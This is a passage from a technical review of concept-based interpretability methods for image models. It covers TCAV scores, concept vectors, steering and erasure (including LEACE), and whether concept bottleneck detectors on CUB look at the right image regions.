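3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points to the striped side.
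4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score h changes when the activations move slightly along v. This is the directional derivative:

   S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

   The gradient ∇h lists how much the score changes per unit of each activation.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative:

   TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs).

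For example, take a layer with two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.1 |
| 3 | (3.0, −1.0) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 1, although stripes affect its class score a tenth as much. The TCAV score can therefore be 1 even when the effect is too small to change any decision. If the class score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1.

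Any two sets of photographs give a vector, even two random ones, so the score needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the average score with the scores of vectors trained on random images alone. The test usefully rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. But with 500 runs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, such as an average of 0.53 when the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The repeats also change only the random photographs, so the test can't reveal a problem with the striped ones.

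### Captions and retinas

In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two ImageNet classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and the concept "female" for "apron". Using only 30 photographs per concept, they also found that arms mattered for "dumbbell", which fits earlier pictures of what activates that output. These results are plausible, but nobody knows which concepts such networks actually use.

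Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks for which they could estimate the answer. The networks had to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart in photographs with a word written on them. In one training set, the word always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced it with some probability, up to 100%. A network could learn from the picture, the word or both. To see which, they tested the networks on photographs without words, where accuracy should stay high only if a network relies on the picture.

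For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV score. This is good evidence that TCAV can track a known change in what a network uses, though it comes from only four networks and two classes. Accuracy without captions also shows only whether the picture is enough to classify the image, not how much a caption contributes when present.

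In the same experiment, 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants didn't judge TCAV scores, so the result is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for TCAV.

In the medical application, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) in photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and relying on these aneurysms could explain the error. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less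 weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

### The classifier's vector can point the wrong way

Training a classifier finds the weights that best separate two sets of images, but these can differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the concept appears. Suppose unit 1 equals an image's brightness, plus 1 if there are stripes, and unit 2 equals only the brightness. The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the brightness, so its weight vector points along (1, −1). But adding stripes changes only unit 1, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

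Suppose the class score is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, so its gradient is (1, 2). The derivative along (1, 0) is 1, so stripes raise the score. The derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so TCAV would show stripes lowering the score for every image.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show the same problem in simulations and propose a simple alternative, the pattern-based vector:

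v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it).

In the example this gives (1, 0), as long as striped and plain images are equally bright on average.

They tested both kinds of vector in real networks by inserting concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. For each image, the true direction is the activations with the concept minus those without it. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classification network, the difference in means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier's vector better separated images with the concept from those without it. This comparison favours the difference in means, because the average of the true directions is itself a difference in means.

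Pahde and colleagues generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings, so that a network had to use that part. They then measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors always reached the maximum distance, but classifier vectors did not. For "wing" in VGG16, noise in the classifier vector made the overall sensitivity negative.

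In ResNet18, every kind of vector reached the maximum, but this may mean little. Little more than average pooling and a linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, so the gradients may hardly differ between images. That would push any vector's score towards 0 or 1, and the measure is at its maximum for both.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the vector, to make them ignore the timestamp. In VGG16, the pattern-based vector reduced the share of the evidence that a saliency method placed on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the best classifier vector reduced it only to 54%. In the other two networks, neither kind of vector made much difference.

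The difference in means is therefore usually the better choice for TCAV, while a classifier is better for deciding whether a concept is present. But if photographs of striped things contain more grass than the other photographs, the difference in means for stripes also includes grass. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern-based vectors and tries to separate such correlated concepts.

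### Entangled concepts and disagreeing layers

Nicolson and colleagues studied this kind of mixing with Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. In one version every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and in another only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each and computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had consistently high scores. In the second, red did too, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar than in the first.

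They call the score for red misleading because the second network correctly classified every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its colour. This shows that the network didn't need red, but TCAV measures red's effect on the class score, and a network could well treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without needing it. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the class score would show whether this network does.

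Even without such correlations in the data, a vector can represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Mutually exclusive concepts often had vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, so moving towards "red" also meant moving away from "blue" and "green".

TCAV scores can also change from layer to layer. In a network trained on Elements, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes influenced the "tiger" class in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

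Some disagreement is unavoidable. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ in successive layers would have the same effect only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every activation a, where f is the computation between the layers. A unit that outputs zero for negative inputs already breaks this rule. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, and adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors in different layers represent different components of the concept.

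They measured how well the layers agree with a score that is 1 if the results for all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they are evenly split. With four layers, a split of three to one gives 0.5. The average score was 0.841 for Elements, where 23% of scores were 0.5 or lower, and 0.868 for the ResNet-50, where 14% were. Most conclusions therefore hold across layers, but there is a fair chance that a result from a single layer does not.

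A concept vector can also encode location, because TCAV keeps every position of the activation map. Vectors trained on pictures with stripes on the left gave high weight to the left side. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", scores were high for stripes on the left but often didn't differ from the baseline for stripes on the right. Image-level labels alone wouldn't reveal that the stripes in all the examples happened to be on one side.

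Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept vectors in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the similarities one would expect, and plotting the weight of each position. These checks take little extra work, and they provide several results to compare instead of a single TCAV score. Inconsistencies between the results make errors easier to notice. The choice of probe images also matters, including the images without the concept.

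### Reading a model's own answer

Another approach, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (DaP), uses models that answer questions about images. In these models, a language model takes the patch vectors from the vision encoder, along with a question, and scores every possible next word. DaP uses the gradient itself as the direction, whereas TCAV gets a direction from labelled images and uses the gradient to test whether that direction matters.

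Suppose the question is "Is the car rusty? Answer yes or no." DaP averages the vectors of the patches that cover the car into one vector u. It then approximates the language model with a straight line:

score("yes") − score("no") ≈ d · (u − u₀).

Here u₀ is the average of u over a few example images, and d is the gradient of the left side with respect to u, averaged over the same images. If d = (0.5, −1) and an image differs from the average by (2, 0.5), the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so DaP outputs "yes". The approximation also has a constant term, which DaP leaves out because it would outweigh the part that depends on the image. For colours, the constant term made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red" whatever the image showed.

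The same direction can steer the model. For every patch on the car, DaP replaces the patch vector p with

p + α |u| d/|d|,

where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as u.

The experiments used the Visual Attributes in the Wild dataset and Qwen3-VL-4B, with 16 example objects that have each attribute and 16 that don't. For colours and object names, every method learned from 16 examples of each of four options:

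| | Trained probe | DaP | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 570 yes-or-no attributes | 69.6% | 73.7% | 83.0% |
| Correct, colour | 55.0% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Correct, object name | 86.8% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| Answer steered as intended, 570 attributes | 38.6% | 89.5% | – |
| Answer steered as intended, colour | 26.0% | 83.5% | – |
| Answer steered as intended, object name | 9.7% | 43.8% | – |

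The trained probe was better at object names than both DaP and the model, so the encoder's output seems to contain information about the object that the model's answers don't fully reflect. DaP is meant to reproduce the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so its agreement with the model matters more than its accuracy. On the 570 attributes, DaP agreed with the model 76.0% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the trained probe. But always giving the model's most common answer for each attribute would match the model 58.6% of the time, so DaP's straight line misses much of what the model does.

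DaP does worst on attributes of small parts. For "black haired", the model was right 93.9% of the time and DaP 61.0%, possibly because averaging over a whole person dilutes the few patches that show hair.

DaP also requires the object's location. The paper describes using object masks, but its experiments used the patches inside a bounding box. Averaging over all the patches lowered accuracy on the attributes to 70.6%, even though the images were already cropped around the object. DaP doesn't train on labels, but it still requires them for choosing examples. With random examples, its accuracy was 66.7%, lower than the trained probe's.

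### What successful steering shows

The 89.5% is less surprising than it looks because, near the example images, d is by construction the direction in which a step of a given length raises the "yes" output the most. Steering along d can push the model towards an answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model normally represents rust along d.

Other results make it more likely that steering changes what the model perceives. The test questions were worded differently from those used to produce the directions, and steering succeeded 83.0% of the time when the colour questions were in Chinese, about the same as in English. When steering was just strong enough to work 40% of the time, it flipped only 2.6% of the answers about unrelated attributes, so d isn't simply a direction for saying "yes". The trained probe flipped 6.2%. Steering along d changed the object's name in 4.7% of cases, compared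 with 16.8% for the probe. The 89.5% result came from stronger steering, so these side-effect rates don't apply to it.

In one picture, the model took a taxi's blur as a sign that it was moving. After steering removed "blurry", the model said the taxi had stopped, although the question didn't mention blur. One would expect this if the model uses the attribute, but it is a single, selected example. With four attributes steered at once, some didn't show up in the answers to indirect questions.

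### Erasing a concept

Unlike steering, which adds a concept, erasure removes one. If the network used the attribute, erasing it should change the output. *LIBERTy* (2026) defines the effect of a concept as the difference between a model's predictions before and after erasure.

An older method trains a linear probe, removes the direction of its weights from the representation, and repeats this until new probes fail. This can remove other information along with the concept. In the example of the units for stripes and brightness, the first probe's direction is (1, −1). Removing it leaves both units equal to the brightness plus half the value for stripes, so a new probe still finds the stripes. The second round removes both the stripes and the brightness, which leaves nothing in either unit. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain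 conditions, the first round can delete the feature the network needs for its main task and leave the concept untouched.

The damage can be large. According to *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds on a language model removed 360 dimensions and still didn't fully hide parts of speech. After removing that much, it is hard to attribute a change in the output to the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the number of rounds as the main cause of the damage.

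LEACE avoids repeated rounds by making the average representation the same for images with and without the concept, while changing the representations as little as possible. In the example, it would compute the stripes as unit 1 minus unit 2 and correct only unit 1, so the brightness information would remain. No linear probe can then predict the concept better than a constant guess on the images used to fit LEACE.

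This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. If half the striped images have a value of −1, half have 1, and all plain images have 0, both groups average 0, but a nonlinear reader can easily tell them apart. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested this on CelebA with four vision encoders. After they erased an attribute, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces. Small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so an unchanged output after erasure doesn't prove that the network ignores the attribute.

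A change in the output after erasing an attribute can also mislead. He and colleagues erased information about chest tubes from representations of X-rays and trained linear probes to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The average difference between representations of images with and without a tube therefore includes much of the difference the disease makes, and erasure removes both. The AUC for the disease fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Even among images without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808, a loss that can't come from hiding tubes in those images.

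Their remedy is to equalise the averages separately among images with and without the disease, which brought the AUC back up to 0.865. This requires labels for both the disease and the tubes. He and colleagues were studying privacy, so they didn't test whether an existing classifier had used the tubes.

### An erased property that came back

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used erasure to test directly whether a model uses a concept. They studied AION-1, which takes images of galaxies and measurements of their brightness, and used it to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. The concept was spatial extent, or how widely a galaxy's light is spread, and its label is one number for the whole image.

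Zhang and colleagues applied LEACE after the first of the encoder's twelve blocks. Before the erasure, a linear probe for spatial extent explained 90% of the variation there, and afterwards it explained none. But midway through the second block, a probe could explain 91% again. LEACE had worked on the average over all patches, so later computation could presumably rebuild the property from what remained in the individual patches.

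Even so, the share of variation in redshift that a probe on the final representation could explain fell by 0.054, from about 0.92. Erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by 0.011. Spatial extent therefore seems to contribute to the prediction, and the 0.054 drop may understate how much, since the network recovered most of the erased information. However, the shuffled control can't rule out the chest-tube problem, because erasing a random direction doesn't also remove a property correlated with spatial extent.

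The study also shows that a probe is a poor guide to where a network uses a property. The first block has twelve attention heads, which are parallel components that move information between patches. Probes predicted spatial extent best from head 1, but setting that head's output to zero hardly affected the redshift predictions, because the other eleven heads together carried the same information. Probes did worst on head 3, yet removing it lowered the explained variation in redshift by 0.052, far more than removing any other head in the block.

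### Activations the network never produces

All these interventions assume that the later layers process the altered activations as they would those of a real image. In the example with stripes and brightness, a plain image with a brightness of 0.2 puts both units at 0.2. Adding the classifier's vector (1, −1) changes them to 1.2 and −0.8. If brightness can't be negative, no image produces these values, so the later layers' response to them provides little evidence about whether the network uses stripes. Setting a unit to zero causes the same problem if its activation normally stays between 3 and 5. The output may change because the activations are unlike those from real images, even if the network never used the concept.

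Smaller steps reduce this risk, so Nicolson and colleagues scaled their vectors to the typical size of the layer's activations. But a short step can still produce a combination that never occurs. Comparing the step with a random one of the same length shows how much damage any step of that size does.

Zhang and colleagues used a more specific check, replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob or a wide blur of the same brightness. Both made the redshift predictions worse, but the blob worsened them most for widely spread galaxies, and the blur for compact ones. If the predictions had worsened only because the images were unusual, all galaxies should have been affected about equally.

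Another solution is to borrow activations from a real image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each image with a version that lacks one visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer, they replace the activations where the cue was with those from the paired image, and compute

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the paired image).

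Suppose the class score is 10 with the water and 6 without it. If the local replacement lowers the score from 10 to 9, then W is 1/4, because the replacement has undone a quarter of the water's effect.

W was high in early layers but fell sharply in later ones, by which point the cue's influence had spread to other positions. Every cue in the study had a measurable effect on the output, so a researcher who tested only a late layer would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the water. The method also needs a mask of the cue and a matching image without it, which image-level labels can't provide.

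## Testing whether detectors look at the right part of the image

A network's score for "black tail" can affect its output even if the score isn't based on the tail. The detector may have recognised the species from the head and inferred its usual tail colour. This matters most for concept bottleneck models, which present such scores to people as the reasons for a decision. On CUB, training with the labels used for these models also encourages detectors to rely on the wrong part of the bird.

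### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a class:

predicted class = f(g(x)).

For CUB, g predicts 112 attributes, and f is a single linear layer that predicts one of 200 species from them. A user who disagrees with an attribute's score can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

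There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns from images with concept labels, and f learns from the concept labels alone. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

species loss + λ × concept loss.

The joint model identified 80.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network and 76.0% for the independent model. All three kinds of bottleneck predicted about 97% of the attribute labels correctly. Koh and colleagues took this as a sign that the scores match the concepts they are named after, though they warn in a footnote that a skewed validation set could hide spurious correlations.

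### When the label depends only on the species

That accuracy is much less impressive given how the labels were made. A single crowdworker had judged each image's attributes, and some workers called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

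Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of goldfinches and crows, and the workers label only what they can see:

| Species | "Yellow belly" before the vote | After | "Black legs" before the vote | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 70% of photographs | yes for all | 0% | no for all |
| Crow | 0% | no for all | 60% of photographs | yes for all |

A detector that looks for a yellow belly, and outputs "no" when none is visible, correctly labels 70% of the goldfinches and all the crows, or 85% of the photographs overall. A similar detector for black legs is 80% accurate. Training favours a detector that recognises the species from the bird's head, because it is 100% accurate on both attributes, even in photographs where the belly and legs are out of view.

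The same is true with 200 species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that identifies the species can look up all 112 labels without error. They found that the voted labels agree with the original labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, yet standard bottlenecks trained on voted labels reached about 95%. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because the vote also corrects workers' mistakes and a good detector would agree with the corrections. But the voted and original labels still agreed only about 84% of the time where workers were most certain, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

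Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote ignores hidden parts and differences between male and female or young and adult birds. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adds that the vote can harm fairness.

### Early signs of the problem

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each concept score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly reports that models could predict an attribute of a part without seeing the part. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Margeloiu and colleagues doubt that existing saliency methods suit these models.

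A more direct test is to remove the part from the image. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a bottleneck model assigned "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. Removing the bird's head lowered the probability only to 82.7%.

The problem predates bottleneck models and also occurs without voted labels. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, trained AlexNet on CelebA, which has a separate label for each image. Covering the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the score for "lipstick".

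One method tries to find detectors that look at the wrong part of the image without using test images. It approximates each attribute's score as a weighted sum of activations in an early layer, then compares the weights of two attributes by cosine similarity. People had marked how pairs of attributes should be related, for example that "smiling" and "black hair" are unrelated. A strong similarity between those two would suggest that the network used the same evidence for both, such as the eyes or nose. "Lipstick" was among the four attributes that departed most from the expected relations, even though its error rate of 8.1% was below the average of 11.1%.

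The method also predicted where the network would fail. For the five combinations of attributes that the method flagged as most suspicious, accuracy fell from 73.8% on ordinary images to 40.2% on images with the combination. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose combinations by how unevenly the labels were distributed, accuracy fell less, from 74.1% to 60.4%. Counting which labels occur together is therefore not enough to predict which shortcuts a network will learn.

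### Three measures of locality

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to measure, under controlled conditions, how much concept scores depend on the wrong pixels. It defines the local region L_j(x) of concept j in an image x as a minimal set of pixels from which the concept can be fully predicted. A model respects locality if its score for the concept depends only on that region.

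Under this definition, a bird's head could count as the local region for "yellow belly" in CUB. With voted labels, if the head identifies the species, it also fully predicts the "yellow belly" label. The experiments instead use the part that the attribute's name refers to, which is more useful.

Let g_j(x) be the predicted probability of concept j, between 0 and 1. Locality leakage is the largest change that anyone can cause by altering pixels outside the region:

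leakage = average over j of max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ equals x inside L_j(x).

The altered image x′ can look like nothing a camera would produce. Locality intervention, the second measure, therefore uses only real images:

intervention = average over j of max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ is another image in the dataset with the same label for j.

Locality masking hides either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept i that does not overlap it:

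relevant masking = average over j of |g_j(x with L_j hidden) − g_j(x)|,

irrelevant masking = average over j and i of |g_j(x with L_i hidden) − g_j(x)|.

Suppose a detector gives "black tail" a score of 0.9. If hiding the tail lowers the score by 0.05, to 0.85, and hiding the head lowers it by 0.6, to 0.3, the score depends mainly on the head. A local detector would have high relevant masking and irrelevant masking near zero.

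The intervention measure can't detect the shortcut in the goldfinch example. A detector that recognises every species and looks up its attributes gives the same score to all images with the same label, so its intervention score is a perfect 0. The measure also compares images whose local regions differ, and those differences may cause a change in the detector's score.

### Locality can fail without a shortcut

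Raman and colleagues first tested simple pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. The concepts were "is a square" and "is a triangle" for each position. The shape in one position gave no information about the shapes in the others, so a network couldn't predict a shape better by looking at the wrong position.

Convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but their leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer models. More depth still increased leakage when the number of parameters or the size of the visible area was held constant. It did not increase leakage in fully connected networks, so the effect may be specific to convolutional ones.

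Changes to training did little to reduce leakage. Models trained long enough to reach perfect accuracy had leakage of at least 0.9. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Training on deliberately altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

A perfect score on data without shortcuts therefore doesn't guarantee locality, probably because training only requires correct answers on the training images and doesn't restrict how the detector responds to pixel patterns that never occur in them. This also limits what the result shows, since specially computed changes can fool most image networks. Raman and colleagues found that leakage stayed high when they penalised large changes to the image, but the changes were still designed to mislead.

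The same standard model looks much less flawed when tested by masking. In the table, CEM and ProbCBM are variants that represent each concept by a vector and by a distribution over vectors, respectively. The label-free model gets its concepts from a language model and doesn't need human concept labels. The concepts for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, are ten kinds of object.

| Images and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
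|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the shapes, the standard model had the worst possible leakage, 1.000, but behaved almost ideally under masking. Half the concepts are present in each picture, so a detector that switches from "yes" to "no" when its shape is hidden should change by 0.5 on average. CEM and ProbCBM had lower leakage, 0.724 and 0.635, but hiding an unrelated shape affected them nearly as much as hiding the right one. Raman and colleagues recommend these variants partly because of their lower leakage, but the masking results for the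 shapes favor the standard model.

### Birds with a hidden tail

For CUB, they blacked out pixels up to 30% of the image's width from a part's marked centre, except those closer to another part. For COCO, they blacked out the object's bounding box.

On CUB, hiding the relevant part had almost the same effect (0.113) as hiding an unrelated part (0.107). This similarity is stronger evidence that the detectors don't look at the right part than the low figure of 0.113 alone. Judging by the figures that Koh and colleagues report, only about 10% to 20% of the attribute labels are positive, so even a perfectly local detector that answered "no" whenever a part was hidden would score only 0.1 to 0.2. Filling the hidden area with average pixel values instead of black gave similar results. Scores for tail colour and shape that began with at least 75% confidence also changed little, even under the largest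 masks.

Saralajew and colleagues tested only attributes that were present, so absent ones did not dilute the average. When they blurred the relevant part, CEM's score fell by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than with a random blur. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blur often affected the model without showing up in the score a user would inspect.

### Predicting one concept from the others

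Raman and colleagues also prove a result about when shortcuts exist. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and consider a further concept, such as "circular fruit". A clue is a known concept with a particular value, such as "red fruit" being present. Suppose there are s clues, each true of at least a share β of images, and each clue, when true, indicates the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has

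error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so the predictor would be right at least 92% of the time without looking for anything circular. This assumes that the clues are independent, because only then is 0.7¹⁰ the chance that none of them is true. If all ten always occurred together, they would help the predictor no more than one clue would.

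The theorem shows that a shortcut is available, but not that training will find it. It suggests that data with more varied combinations of concepts should help, and Raman and colleagues tested this by training on between a quarter and all of the combinations in each dataset. Training on more combinations lowered the intervention score. With half of them, the score was 0.06 for the eight-shape pictures and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. However, removing combinations also removes training images, so the benefit may come partly from having more data. Recognising the species can also give a low intervention score, so the CUB result is weak evidence of better locality.

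### The same network with different labels

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against blaming bottleneck models in general without testing them on datasets that label concepts separately for each image. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on CUB with BagNet-33, a network in which the output at each position depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Each concept score is the maximum over all positions, so the patch that produced it can be identified exactly without a saliency method.

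They trained the network once on voted labels and once on the original ones, and never gave it part locations. For attributes that were present and correctly predicted, they checked whether the chosen patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part, in an image 224 pixels wide:

| Part | Voted labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
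| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the network often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. Because only the labels changed, this is the best evidence that voting encourages the shortcut. It also shows that forcing a network to use small patches isn't enough to make it look at the right part, since one small patch of the head may identify the species. Using the original labels only partly fixed the problem. The overall rate rose from 42% to 48%, and the network still rarely found tails or legs.

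### Guiding each concept to its region

Huang and colleagues suspected that average pooling was the cause, because it mixes evidence from the whole image before the model predicts any concept. They replaced it with learned vectors, called prototypes, which the network compares with each position of the activation map.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a related remedy for models without human concept labels. GPT-4o helps produce a list of concepts such as "black beak", and each concept gets one prototype. For each patch of the image, CLIP selects the few concepts whose names fit best. An additional classification task trains each prototype to resemble the patches for which CLIP selected its concept. This gives a map of where each concept probably is. A further loss penalises the difference between that map and a map of how much each position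 influences the concept's score.

They compared the model, LCBM, with three other bottlenecks that don't need human concept labels. One of these, LaBo, has no trained layer for predicting concepts, so they left it out of the location tests. On CUB, its species accuracy was 73.1%, and GPT-4o judged 72.8% of its most influential concepts present. These are the CUB results for the other models:

| Measure | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
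|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Most influential concepts that GPT-4o judged present | 44.7% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Highlighted area includes the part's marked point | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| IoU of highlighted area and the part's box | 28.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Score remaining after blacking out the box | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

LCBM located concepts better, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was larger for photographs of cars, where the highlighted area included the marked point for 71.6% of concepts, compared with 38.3% for LfCBM. For skin diseases, LfCBM was slightly better on that measure.

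On CUB, part of LCBM's advantage probably comes from highlighting a larger area, which is more likely to include the point. LCBM covered 51% of the average box, compared with 38% for LfCBM, but its IoU was hardly higher. The last row is more worrying because nearly four fifths of the score remained after the part was blacked out, so the model still seems to get much of its evidence from elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues don't report a comparison with blacking out an unrelated part, which would show how much of the drop came from damaging the picture. LCBM also inherits CLIP's errors, including its difficulty with fine details.

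### When context is good evidence

Using context may be sensible. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow from its head can say that its tail is black without seeing the tail. Raman and colleagues suggest that models may learn to infer a tail's colour from the chest because parts are hidden in some CUB images. Zhang and colleagues also hesitate to call every such relation a mistake, since rosy cheeks may be reasonable indirect evidence of lipstick.

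Raman and colleagues reply that guessing concepts from context, even accurately, defeats the purpose of a bottleneck model, because the concept scores are supposed to explain the class. If the model infers "black tail" from the species and then uses the black tail to explain its species prediction, the explanation is circular. Predictions from context are also less robust when the surroundings change.

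The reply is convincing when the score is used for explanations or corrections. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if the "curved beak" score tracks the species, f learns to use it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then changes something other than what they intended, though the study did not test corrections directly. The reply is weaker if the aim is only to fill in a likely attribute, as in a search engine for bird photographs. So whether using context counts as an error depends on what the score is for. A model could serve both purposes by reporting separately whether it detects the part and what colour the part probably is.

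### Location labels for validation

Nearly all these tests need the spatial annotation that image-level labels were supposed to avoid. Raman and colleagues needed part centres for CUB and boxes for COCO. Huang and colleagues used CUB's part locations, as did Saralajew and colleagues, and Jeon and colleagues marked points and boxes by hand. Of the three locality measures, only intervention needs no locations, and it can't detect a model that recognises the species. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attributes needs no locations either, but people have to judge how the attributes should be related.

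These tests require a moderate amount of annotation, because only the validation images need locations, and a click is often enough, as in the earlier example of webbed feet. They cannot be used for attributes without a clear location, such as "old". The SUB benchmark instead changes one attribute of a bird in generated images.

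## Testing on image pairs that differ in one attribute

A detector that infers "black tail" from the species is right about almost every photograph of a crow. Taking more photographs doesn't help much, because real cardinals, for example, don't have spotted breasts. An image generator can draw a cardinal with one, and a detector that relies on species will then get the breast wrong. In the earlier example of webbed feet, a researcher can generate images that put every webbed-footed bird on dry land and every other bird in water. The water detector then has an AUC of 0 for webbed feet.

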